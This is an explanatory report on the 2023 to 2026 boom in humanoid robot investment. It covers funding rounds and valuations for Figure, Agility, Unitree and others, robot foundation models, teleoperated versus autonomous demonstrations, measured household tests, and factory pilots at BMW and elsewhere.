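# The humanoid robot investment boom of 2023–2025

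## The money raised and why investors expected robots to improve

A humanoid robot is a machine with a head, a torso and two arms, usually on two legs. Researchers have built them since the 1970s, but few people outside laboratories had any use for one. Between 2023 and 2025, investors put billions of dollars into companies that intended to sell humanoids in large numbers, first to factories and warehouses and later to households. A long-standing argument for the human shape is that workplaces and tools already fit the human body, so a robot of the same build can use them as they are. Apptronik, a Texas robot maker, makes this argument in a passage included in OODA Loop's *Robotics Startup Funding Rises* (2025). A newer reason to invest at that time was that the methods behind large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, seemed to offer a way to make one robot do many jobs.

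Six companies recur in this account. Figure, a Californian company that Brett Adcock founded in 2022, develops general-purpose humanoids for homes and businesses. 1X, which began in Norway, makes NEO, a household robot. Agility Robotics, in Oregon, makes Digit, which carries bins and boxes around warehouses. Apptronik, a spin-off from the University of Texas at Austin, builds Apollo, a robot for factories and warehouses. Tesla, the carmaker, has had a humanoid programme, Optimus, since 2021. Unitree, in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, became known for four-legged robots before it added humanoids.

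"Humanoid" is a loose term, even among these robots. Digit has birdlike legs and grippers for hands, and ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026) reports that Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors the company had never set out to build a machine that looks like a person. Some industry counts also include robots with a human-like upper body on wheels.

### The technical idea

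Until recently, engineers gave a robot a new skill either by programming its movements by hand or by training a neural network on thousands of examples of that one task. Figure argued in *Helix*, the February 2025 announcement of its control software, that both methods cost far too much for a place as varied as a home. A robot foundation model is an attempt at a third method, in which one large network, trained on varied data, controls a robot across many tasks.

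*Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into phases. From about 2018, engineers added ready-made language and vision networks to robots, but only to aid perception; a separate, hand-built controller still determined how the arm moved. In the phase the paper dates to 2022–2023, a single network, called a vision-language-action model, began to turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motor commands.

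The usual historical starting point is RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023. The researchers took a network that could already answer questions about pictures and trained it further on recordings of a one-armed robot on wheels. They wrote every movement as a short string of numbers so that the network could generate movements the way it generated words. The largest version produced only one to three commands a second, which is enough to push a can across a table but far too slow to control a pair of human-like hands.

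Building such a model starts with an operator controlling a robot remotely (teleoperation), often with a headset and gloves, to do a task such as putting a bottle in a refrigerator. A computer records the camera images, the robot's position and the operator's commands at each instant. For Helix, Figure collected about 500 hours of these recordings from several robots and operators. To label them with instructions, the company gave the video clips to another AI model and asked it what request would have led to the action in each.

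Helix, the network that learns from these recordings, starts from an openly available model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already trained on images and text from the internet. Much of the hope that robots will handle many different objects and tasks rests on that earlier training, because it can cover objects that the recordings don't include. In Figure's own example, a robot that heard "Pick up the desert item" chose a toy cactus.

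The network is then trained to predict the operators' movements, a method called imitation learning. It receives the image and instruction from one instant of a recording and outputs a movement. The computer measures the numerical difference between that movement and the operator's, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. The procedure doesn't reward the network for getting the bottle into the refrigerator. Developers hope it will do so by learning to move as the operators did.

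Once the robot runs on its own, speed becomes the problem. A network of 7 billion parameters on the robot's own computer can work through a scene only seven to nine times a second, while a hand that feels a glass slipping has to react much faster. Figure therefore split Helix in two:

- The slow part is the large pretrained network. It takes the camera image, the position of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction, and condenses whatever matters for the task into a list of numbers.
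- The fast part is a network of 80 million parameters, roughly a ninetieth of the size. It reads the latest image together with the latest list from the slow part, and sends out 200 commands a second.

Each command sets 35 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, roughly one per joint, across the wrists, individual fingers, torso and head. The fast part issues 22 to 29 commands for every update from the slow part, so it always works from a slightly outdated goal. Figure built the same delay into the training so that training would match real use. It also trained the two parts together, using errors in the movements to correct both. An extra output estimates how much of the task is complete, which lets the robot stop and move on to the next. Both parts run on two low-power graphics chips inside the robot.

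This version of Helix controlled only the robot's upper body, not its walking. Figure reported that its robots had picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects but did not give a success rate.

Still, it is easy to see why the approach would appeal to investors. If it works, a sentence can teach a robot a new skill that once took hundreds of demonstrations, and one design of robot can serve many kinds of customer. That would remove an old objection to robotics as a business, which was that robots did only a few fixed tasks and a change in the workplace could require new hardware or new programs. 金融界's *AI狂潮下一个风口来了！* (2026; roughly, "The next big thing in the AI craze has arrived!") gives the example of the warehouse robot company Kiva Systems, which Bain Capital Ventures backed in 2004. Other institutions stayed away, and Bain had to take part in round after round until Amazon bought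 Kiva for $775 million in 2012. The same article attributes investors' change in attitude to better models, cheaper computing, labour shortages and the rivalry between the United States and China. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley with 45 years in the field, said he had never seen so much money and attention in it.

Some investors had doubts too. Chatbots learned from the text of the internet, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. People in the industry coined the phrase "hardware tourists" for newcomers who knew software but underestimated how hard it is to make machines reliable. Sarah Guo, founder of the investment firm Conviction, expected the robot revolution to come and investors to lose a great deal of money on it.

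### The main rounds, 2023 to 2025

Most of the companies raised money in rounds from venture capital firms and large technology companies. In a round, a company sells new shares at an agreed price, which implies a value for the whole company. The post-money valuation is this value with the new money included.

| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1X | $23.5 million | undisclosed | OpenAI Startup Fund |
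| May 2023 | Figure | $70 million | undisclosed | Parkway Venture Capital |
| January 2024 | 1X | $100 million | undisclosed | EQT Ventures |
| February 2024 | Figure | $675 million | $2.6 billion | no single lead; Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Jeff Bezos took part |
| early 2025 | Apptronik | $403 million | undisclosed | B Capital and Capital Factory |
| June 2025 | Galbot (Beijing) | about $150 million | undisclosed | CATL Capital |
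| September 2025 | Figure | over $1 billion | $39 billion | Parkway Venture Capital |

Figure (2025) announced on 16 September that its last funding round had passed $1 billion in committed capital at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation in February 2024. One billion dollars buys roughly 2.6% of a company worth $39 billion, so a small group of investors set the price, and the other $38 billion comes from applying that price to shares that were not for sale in the round. "Committed" also means that investors had promised the money but had not necessarily paid it. At the time of the valuation, Figure's robots had got little further commercially than a few factory pilots, which are time-limited trials at a customer's site.

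Figure's technical approach shaped its plans for the money. Besides a factory, it planned to spend on Nvidia chips for training Helix and on a large effort to collect data, including video of people. Nvidia was also an investor, so some of its investment was likely to return as sales.

As of summer 2025, Apptronik had raised the year's largest robotics round, according to Crunchbase, a database of startup funding. The company first announced $350 million, then extended the round to $403 million. It planned to adapt its humanoid robot, Apollo, for work in car plants, electronics factories, warehouses and bottling plants. In early 2026 it raised another $520 million.

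### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for 2025 range from about $3 billion to almost $29 billion. They cover different things, so they could all be correct.

The low figure comes from *All the fundraising deals in the humanoid robotics market*, a list by New Market Pitch, which sells market research. The list's quarterly sums for 2025 add up to just under $3.0 billion. It includes only rounds that became public, and only for startups that specialise in robots with a human-like torso and two arms, on legs or wheels. Figure's round makes up a third of the total. Another $400 million is for an Agility round based on press reports, and without it the total is $2.6 billion. The list uses Apptronik's first announcement, so it undercounts that company's funding by $53 million, and it omits Unitree.

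Crunchbase counted just over $6 billion in funding for all kinds of robotics, including surgical robots and manufacturing automation, by about the end of July 2025. That is twice the humanoid figure, over a period little more than half as long.

PitchBook, another financial data firm, puts the full-year total for "robotics and physical AI" at $28.7 billion, according to 金融界. Physical AI is a loose term for software that acts on the world through machines. The largest 2026 deals in the same article include $5 billion for Anduril, a defence contractor, and $1.75 billion for Saronic, which builds crewless ships. If PitchBook's category is broad enough to include such companies, and New Market Pitch's list is nearly complete, humanoid makers received around a tenth of the money.

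PitchBook's series is still the better guide to growth over time, because the firm uses the same category throughout. It shows investment rising nearly sixfold, from less than $5 billion in 2020 to $28.7 billion in 2025. These figures cover robots of all kinds. According to the investment firm F-Prime, humanoids and general-purpose robot models were the two fastest-growing areas of robotics investment in 2025.

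None of these totals includes Optimus, because Tesla funds the programme from its own budget rather than through investment rounds. Optimus has no separate valuation, and outsiders can invest in it only by buying Tesla shares. The totals therefore understate spending on humanoids by an amount that only Tesla knows. The example of XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, shows how arbitrary this exclusion is. Its robot business raised more than $900 million in August 2026 in its first outside round, according to 虎嗅网's *具身机器人，凛冬将至* (2026) (roughly, "A harsh winter is coming for embodied robots"), and only then was the programme included in such counts.

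### 2026: more money and two stock market listings

The boom continued into 2026. Companies in PitchBook's category raised $33.4 billion in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. Humanoid startups on New Market Pitch's narrower list raised $1.3 billion in the first quarter, up from $360 million a year earlier.

A growing share of the money went to companies that build AI models for robots rather than the robots themselves. Skild AI raised $1.4 billion in January in a round led by SoftBank, and Physical Intelligence raised about $1 billion in May. The pattern was similar in China. According to a Zhongtai Securities count quoted by 虎嗅网, companies whose main business is the robot's "brain" raised 22.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while makers of whole robots raised 5.6 billion.

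Stock market investors then put a value on two of the makers. Agility went public by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a shell company that sells its shares to the public, then merges with a private business, which takes over its place on the exchange (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*). The June 2026 terms valued Agility at $2.5 billion, about a sixteenth of Figure's valuation, although its robot Digit had been moving bins for paying customers for some time.

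The deal that took Agility Robotics public raised $465 million before expenses, according to Rojas (2026) in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. About $164 million came from the shell company (SPAC), after some of its shareholders had taken their cash back. Private investors led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn put in $201 million, and a separate funding round supplied $100 million. The shares opened on 5 November at $11.26, above the merger price of $10. FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc* page listed them at $6.94 on 18 November. Shares in companies that list through a SPAC often fall soon afterwards, so two weeks of trading is weak evidence about humanoids in particular.

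Unitree sold shares at 150.80 yuan in its listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's technology board. They opened on 19 August 2026 at 1,100 yuan, which valued the company at 444.9 billion yuan, and closed the day 460% above the offer price. A week later Unitree was worth 239.3 billion yuan, about 877 times its annual earnings, according to *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026). Reuters reported that the slide had raised fears of a bubble in China, according to *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%* (Dina, 2026).

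Reported losses in Unitree's market value vary with the starting point. Ma's figure of 205.6 billion yuan measures the fall from the opening peak to 26 August. Two days earlier, Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* (2026) reported a loss of nearly 100 billion yuan, which is consistent with measuring from the first day's close.

Unitree's peak value, like Figure's $39 billion, was based on the sale of a small part of the company. Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026) puts first-day trading at 23.16 billion yuan and the turnover rate at 85%. That rate normally covers only the shares that holders are free to sell, which would make those shares worth about 27 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the company. On 19 October Unitree was worth about 200.6 billion yuan. That was less than half the peak, but shares bought at the offer price were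 still worth more than three times what investors had paid.

### The Chinese slowdown

Chinese data firms track funding for "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls a physical body, which includes more than humanoids. Their totals, in yuan, overlap with the global dollar totals above, so adding the two would count some funding twice.

One such firm, ITjuzi, counted 322 rounds worth 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* (2026) gives ITjuzi's third-quarter figure as 33.3 billion yuan, 29% below the average of 46.8 billion for the previous two quarters. The size of the drop is uncertain because 虎嗅网, also citing ITjuzi, reports 31.3 billion yuan for August alone, which would leave only 2 billion for July and September together. The two figures are very unlikely to use the same definition.

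The direction is clearer, because the autumn counts all show a slowdown. In the first half of October the sector closed 19 rounds worth 4.9 billion yuan. A national holiday fell in those two weeks, but even double that sum is less than a third of the August figure. From the start of October to 18 November there were 70 rounds, of which just two exceeded 1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026). The first half of the year had 25 rounds of that size, so the monthly rate fell from about four to little more than one. HongShan, one of China's best-known venture firms, joined at least 20 rounds in the first half, eight in the third quarter and none in the fourth by 18 November. Announcements tend to trail deals by months, so the slowdown may have started earlier, or gone further, than the counts suggest.

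The most likely cause is the stock market. Venture investors get their money back when a company lists or is bought. In early September, The Information and then Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had informally slowed the listings of some humanoid companies because of concern about high valuations and revenue from government-backed projects. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and the regulator did not comment. But investors behaved as if listing had become harder. Wang Han, a partner at Laurel Ventures, told Yicai Global that his firm had worried about missing the boom in the first half of the year, but stopped worrying once it judged that fewer of these companies would be able to list.

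Valuations adjusted unevenly. Makers of sensors and robot hands still raised money easily, as did a few leading companies. AgiBot, a Shanghai humanoid maker, was reportedly seeking new funds at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan. Below the leaders, existing shareholders were offering shares at a valuation of 12 billion yuan, while few investors would join a new round at 22 billion.

Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026) counts at least 29 Chinese robotics companies that had gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025. Infore Robotics, typical of the better-connected ones, was backed by affiliates of ByteDance and Meituan and reached a valuation of $500 million ten months after its founding in 2020. In 2025 it lost 67 million yuan on revenue of 4.33 million, and it entered liquidation in July 2026. Wujing Dynamics announced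 orders of nearly 1 billion yuan in June 2026, half of them framework agreements and half local "reserve" orders. By August it had stopped paying its staff.

The list is weaker evidence about humanoids than it looks, because three of the companies on it made other kinds of robots. Infore made industrial robots, Wujing made four-legged robots for inspecting power and chemical plants, and Smorobot, which could not collect payment fast enough, sold pool-cleaning robots. A more relevant case is K-Scale Labs, a Californian startup developing low-cost humanoids. It dissolved with about $400,000 left in the bank, refunded its customers and released its technology for anyone to use.

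## Demonstrations, remote operators and measured tests

When investors valued Figure at $39 billion, few people outside the industry had seen a humanoid robot at work. Most of what the public knew came from videos and stage shows that the robots' makers had arranged. Several of these left viewers unsure whether a computer or a person was controlling the robot.

### Who was moving the robot

In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of Optimus taking a shirt out of a basket and folding it on a table. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's. In a follow-up post Musk wrote that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously but certainly would in future, and without needing a fixed table and a box with only one shirt. Tesla had used this setup to make the task easier.

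In October 2024, at Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles, Optimus robots served drinks, chatted and played games with guests. Musk told the audience that the robots would walk among them, but he didn't mention operators. Some guests asked the robots whether people were controlling them, and at least one guest was told that a human was assisting. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots' own software handled the walking but Tesla staff controlled many of the interactions remotely, so guests who chatted with a robot were in effect talking to a person.

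At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some of the water bottles it was handing out, lifted both hands to its face and fell on its back. It looked like a person pulling off a headset, and many viewers concluded that a remote operator had left the session too early. That is the most natural explanation, since the robot wasn't wearing a headset, but it rests on a few seconds of video. News reports in the following days carried no explanation from Tesla. Two months earlier, Musk had said that AI, not a remote operator, was controlling Optimus in a kung fu video. Tesla was therefore evidently using both methods, and viewers had to rely on the company to tell them which one they were watching.

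1X was much more open about its use of remote operators. It began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or about $500 a month. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot and found that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled every chore she saw it do. Fetching a bottle of water took just over a minute, and putting three items in a dishwasher took five minutes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, didn't dispute this, but defended the practice on the grounds that customers would know about the operators and agree to them. If NEO had not learned a chore, the owner could book a 1X employee to do it through the robot, and 1X would get a recording to train NEO with. The company promised that operators would connect only with the owner's permission, and that owners could blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits.

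The argument about data is reasonable, since real homes are more varied than a laboratory. But until the training works, the buyer is paying for housekeeping by a remote operator who can see into the home through a camera, and 1X has to pay that operator's wages. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, judged that 1X's film of NEO watering plants did not appear autonomous either.

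When the carmaker XPeng presented its humanoid Iron in November 2025, the robot walked so smoothly under its soft covering that some audience members wondered whether there was a human inside (eWeek, *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo*). XPeng brought the robot back on stage the next day, and staff cut open the covering on its leg to reveal the machinery. This disproved the rumour but did not show whether Iron chose its own movements, followed a recorded routine or had an operator backstage.

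### How to judge a demonstration

Even if a film shows a robot working autonomously, viewers need to know how many attempts the company made. A robot that completes a task once in ten tries on average has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries, and the company will post a successful attempt.

In a film Figure released in early 2026, its robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure said it believed this was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports 61 consecutive actions without human intervention, but notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. Without those figures, the film is good evidence that the robot can do the task but provides almost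 no evidence of how often it succeeds.

Editing can hide pauses and failures, and speeding up the film hides slowness. Rivière and Denain found bedroom-tidying footage accelerated up to ten times.

The setting of a demonstration is the hardest thing for outsiders to check, because the robot may have trained in the same room where the company films it. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence robot that unlocks a door with a key. It turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it trained on that particular lock.

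Figure's hour-long film of package handling, from 2025, is more convincing than most demonstrations. A humanoid picked parcels off a conveyor belt, turned them so a scanner could read the barcodes, and put them on another belt. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes the session as "fully autonomous". The company released the film uncut, which left it little room to choose the best take, and the robot's mistakes are included. Figure claimed about 95% accuracy and, in *Scaling Helix*, described the system as approaching human-level speed, but Rivière and Denain put the robot at roughly four times slower than an average worker. Viewers still had to take Figure's word that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and the film didn't show how it would cope with a different warehouse.

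### Physical Intelligence's test of its training data

A measured test fixes the task, the number of attempts and the definition of success in advance, and reports failures as well as successes. Such tests are expensive and therefore rare, so most of the numbers come from the companies themselves. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that someone has to supply the robots and reset the scene after every attempt. In RoboArena, a shared test in which volunteers compare pairs of control programs, some teams signed up as assessors but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations.

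Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports one of the more informative company tests. The company tested mobile manipulators, which are arms on a wheeled base rather than humanoids, in homes that were absent from the training data. It also trained versions of the model with one kind of data left out, to find out which kinds mattered. One test used conditions close to the training data, and in the other, the robot had to put named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer.

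| Training data | Success, close to training | Success, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns come from different tasks, so results can only be compared within a column. Web data made almost no difference in familiar conditions but added 20 points with unfamiliar objects, which supports the case for pretraining on internet data. Recordings from many different homes mattered even more. But removing a source also reduces the total amount of data, so some of each drop may come from less data rather than less variety.

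The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did almost as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is encouraging because collecting data from 100 homes is practical.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure ran a stricter test in September 2026, this time with a humanoid. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had its Figure 03 robots tidy toys, fold towels and make beds under the control of a new model, Helix 2.5. 박정환 (2026) describes the rules in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (roughly, "Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that did housework in 30 homes it had never seen"). Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or pull two pillows and both corners of a duvet into place and smooth the duvet. There was no partial credit, and an attempt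 failed if time ran out or a person intervened for safety.

Figure called the test "zero-shot", a term for doing something without specific training, which was true of the homes and the objects but not of the chores. The company had trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data collected elsewhere, and kept each version unchanged for all 30 homes.

The main comparison was with a model of the same design that had the same training on the chores but had not first learned from Index, Figure's collection of data on human activity gathered through an app. According to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week.

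| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives the bottom-left figure as 9%, but the counts work out at 8.3%.)

The difference is far too large to be luck. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) (roughly, "Figure sends a robot into strangers' homes unprepared for the first time") adds that the assessment was blind and that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data. But the comparison favors Index, because the weaker model started from random weights and had only the chore data to learn from. A better test of whether Index is worth its cost would compare the Index model with one pretrained on internet data, as the original Helix was,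 then trained on the same chore data and tested in the same homes.

Figure also reported a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and the result. It trained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data and measured the gap between the movement each model predicted and the correct one. This error fell with each doubling, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. A steady fall in prediction error doesn't guarantee that robots will complete more chores, which investors would care about more.

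极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) (roughly, "Figure AI claims a scaling law for robots, but rivals say it can't generalise at all") collects competitors' objections. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, which is also developing a household robot, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, took the numbers as proof that imitation learning does not generalise. That goes too far, because a method that couldn't generalise at all would not have made 94 beds in unfamiliar homes. Zhao's objection is stronger, since few people would leave a robot alone in the house if it failed nearly half the time.

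### How small errors add up

Zhao's company, Sunday, had reported that its own robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Sunday counted single garments, whereas Figure's 62% for towels counted sets of four. If each towel is an independent attempt, a robot that completes 62% of sets succeeds with about 89% of towels. The same calculation gives about 94% per toy, so Figure's robot may have handled individual objects best in the toy chore, where its score was lowest. These are upper estimates, because the rate per object is lower if failures cluster in a few bad attempts. Sunday's rate would give about 96% for a set of four, which is still higher than Figure's 62%, though by a slightly smaller margin, and Sunday's robot didn't have to put the laundry in a basket.

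Physical Intelligence's 94% is also an average over individual objects, so it isn't comparable with Figure's 56% for whole chores.

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, a robot completes *n* steps in a row with probability *p* to the power *n*. A robot that gets 99% of steps right would therefore complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete it 99% of the time, the robot would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

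This matters much less on a conveyor belt, where a robot that mishandles one parcel in 20 can go on to the next and leave the rejects to a person. In a long household chore, one uncorrected mistake can spoil everything that follows.

A robot that notices and retries failed steps is much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose it detects every failed step and tries again once, with the same 99% chance of success. A step then fails only when both tries fail, or one time in 10,000, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. If the robot recovers from only half of its failures, the chance is about 61%. So a company may gain more by teaching a robot to recover than by making its first attempt slightly more reliable.

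A robot can recover from a mistake only if the mistake is reversible, such as dropping a toy rather than a glass. The second try also has to differ from the first, or it may fail for the same reason. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) (roughly, "Figure's new model does chores in 30 unfamiliar homes") describes a promising case from Figure's footage, in which the robot misses the last toy and reaches for it again from another angle.

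### A humanoid in a replica supermarket

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work it takes to get a humanoid to do even one simple job. The researchers were part of an effort to put a humanoid in a working supermarket, and they ran their own test with a Unitree G1 in a replica store. The robot had to take a bag of crisps from a box on a trolley, turn and place it on a shelf. The researchers started with GR00T N1.6, an openly available robot foundation model, and added 81 teleoperated demonstrations, about 51 minutes in total.

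Ordinary training on these demonstrations produced no successes in 50 attempts. The researchers then added wrist cameras, limited the hand to open or closed, highlighted the empty part of the shelf in the camera image, smoothed the movements and removed poor demonstrations. After these changes, the robot succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts (32%). The researchers cut the operator's mistakes from the recordings but kept the recoveries, since a robot that has learned only from perfect runs has no example to follow when something goes wrong.

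Next they let the robot practise, with a person stepping in to correct it. They labelled the movements that led to better results and retrained the model, and the rate rose from 32% to 42%. After a second round of practice, it fell to 22%. The researchers suspect that the robot's own attempts had begun to crowd out the human demonstrations in the training data. They acknowledge that, with 50 attempts per version, the rise to 42% could easily be chance.

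Practice also had the side effect of making the robot stop after one bag, when it had previously managed up to four in a row. This happened because the scoring gave a finished placement a higher value than the movements needed to go back for the next bag. A success rate for single bags would not have shown this change.

### Epoch AI's review

The tests above cover a handful of tasks. In a broader February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated the best robot of any shape for each of 14 tasks. They based their ratings on published demonstrations, deployments and interviews, and did not run their own tests.

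Eleven of the tasks involve handling objects. Two were at an early research stage: assembling IKEA furniture and cooking simple meals. Five had significant limits even in the laboratory, including cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish. Three worked reasonably well in controlled settings: handling packages, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. Only one, picking and placing varied items in warehouses, was in full commercial use. The reviewers think the main obstacle is transferring skills to new places and objects. They consider speed a smaller one, because a robot that takes half an hour over the laundry still saves its owner time.

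Ratings like these can go out of date quickly. In February the reviewers had no sign that Figure's robot could tidy a place it had not trained in, but by September Figure had tested this. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of the "Robot Olympics" challenges told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers but no sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots had managed tasks he had expected to require a sense of force, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. Their average success rate on his challenges was around 52%, according to Rivière and Denain.

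The reviewers give two non-humanoid robots as examples for the task in full commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks and stows items, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists the reviewers interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%.

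## Robots at work in factories and warehouses

The fullest public record of a humanoid doing factory work comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure finished an 11-month pilot in November 2025. Its robot, Figure 02, worked in the body shop, where workers normally take sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and place them on a fixture for welding. The robot had to place three parts per load, each within 5 millimetres of the right position. Conventional robot arms then welded them.

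Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists more than 90,000 parts loaded in more than 1,250 hours of running time. That is about 72 parts an hour, or one three-part load every two and a half minutes. The job allowed 84 seconds per load, or nearly 130 parts an hour, so the robot averaged a little over half that rate. The robot itself may not have been slow, since running time could include waiting for the line.

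The robot loaded 90,000 parts at three per load, which makes 30,000 loads. It therefore probably contributed one load to each of the 30,000 cars in the title, or three of the hundreds of sheet-metal parts in a car body.

The 1,250 hours over 11 months average about 114 a month, whereas a ten-hour shift every weekday would give about 217. BMW Group describes ten months of ten-hour weekday shifts, which would total nearly 2,200 hours. Most likely, full shifts began only partway through. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, which roughly matches the "six months of daily runtime" Figure mentions in its own account.

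Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) lists two robots. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (roughly, "$39 billion: the triple bubble at Figure"; 周, 2026), which summarises a Forbes investigation, reports that only one worked at a time while the other charged. BMW therefore had two humanoids on site to fill one workstation. Neither company has specified whether the 1,250 hours are per robot or combined, but they must be combined. Two robots taking turns for 1,250 hours each would have needed 2,500 hours, and 11 months of such shifts contain fewer than that.

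Figure set three goals: the 84-second cycle, more than 99% of loads placed correctly in each shift, and no human interventions. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* reports the first two as results, but Figure presented them only as requirements and targets. Assembly Magazine noted that the company had not shared data on how well the robots met them. The goals are also hard to meet together. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has about 240 loads, so a robot that placed 99% of them correctly would make two or three mistakes and have to correct them all itself to avoid an intervention.

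Figure reported few hardware failures, without giving a count, and said the forearm failed most often. The forearm fits three independent movements into a small space and has trouble shedding heat. Months of shifts will expose this kind of weakness, which a short film is unlikely to show. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and some moving cables from the wrist.

### The dispute over Figure's "fleet"

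In February 2025, while the pilot was under way, Figure's chief executive Brett Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesman told Del Rey (2025), for the Fortune article *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI ...*, that a single robot was working at any given time and was practising with parts outside production hours. It moved to live production around March, still as one robot doing one task.

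Figure didn't answer Fortune's questions before publication. Afterwards Adcock accused the magazine of "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and said the company's lawyers would pursue remedies that could include a defamation claim, according to The Mimic, a website that covers humanoid robots. The site found no public sign of a lawsuit.

The later figures partly support both sides. The robot later worked full shifts on a live line, and BMW confirmed the totals. But nothing that Figure or BMW published afterwards shows that a fleet was at work in February, when Adcock made his claim. The distinction mattered commercially because Figure was reportedly trying to raise $1.5 billion at the time.

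BMW reported that movements trained in the laboratory had transferred to stable shift work faster than expected. In June 2026 it announced a new logistics job for Figure 03 at Spartanburg, which Torka describes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. This job is common in car plants, so success would open a larger market than sheet-metal loading.

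Figure's film of the new project shows four robots. According to 周, BMW told Forbes that only one of them did the work and that Figure had five to ten employees on site to help the filming go smoothly. Counting the robots in a company's film is therefore a poor way to estimate how many a customer uses, and the number of employees at the filming doesn't show how many people were needed to run the robot.

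### Digit's rented robots

Agility's Digit has a longer commercial record, mostly in the narrower job of moving plastic bins called totes. The logistics company GXO tried Digit in late 2023 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that handles clothing for Spanx, and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. Digit takes totes from wheeled robots there and puts them on a conveyor.

In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the site. The robots were doing useful work for a paying customer, but the volume was small. The total averages about 270 totes per working day since the start of the contract, which a worker moving one tote a minute would finish in four and a half hours.

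Two other customers use Digit in manufacturing. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, uses it to move parts at a plant in South Carolina. Schaeffler also bought a minority stake in Agility, so its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than an outside customer's would be. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary signed a contract in February 2026 after a year-long pilot. The robots unload totes of parts from automated tugger vehicles at a plant in Ontario, and the initial fleet had fewer than a dozen of them.

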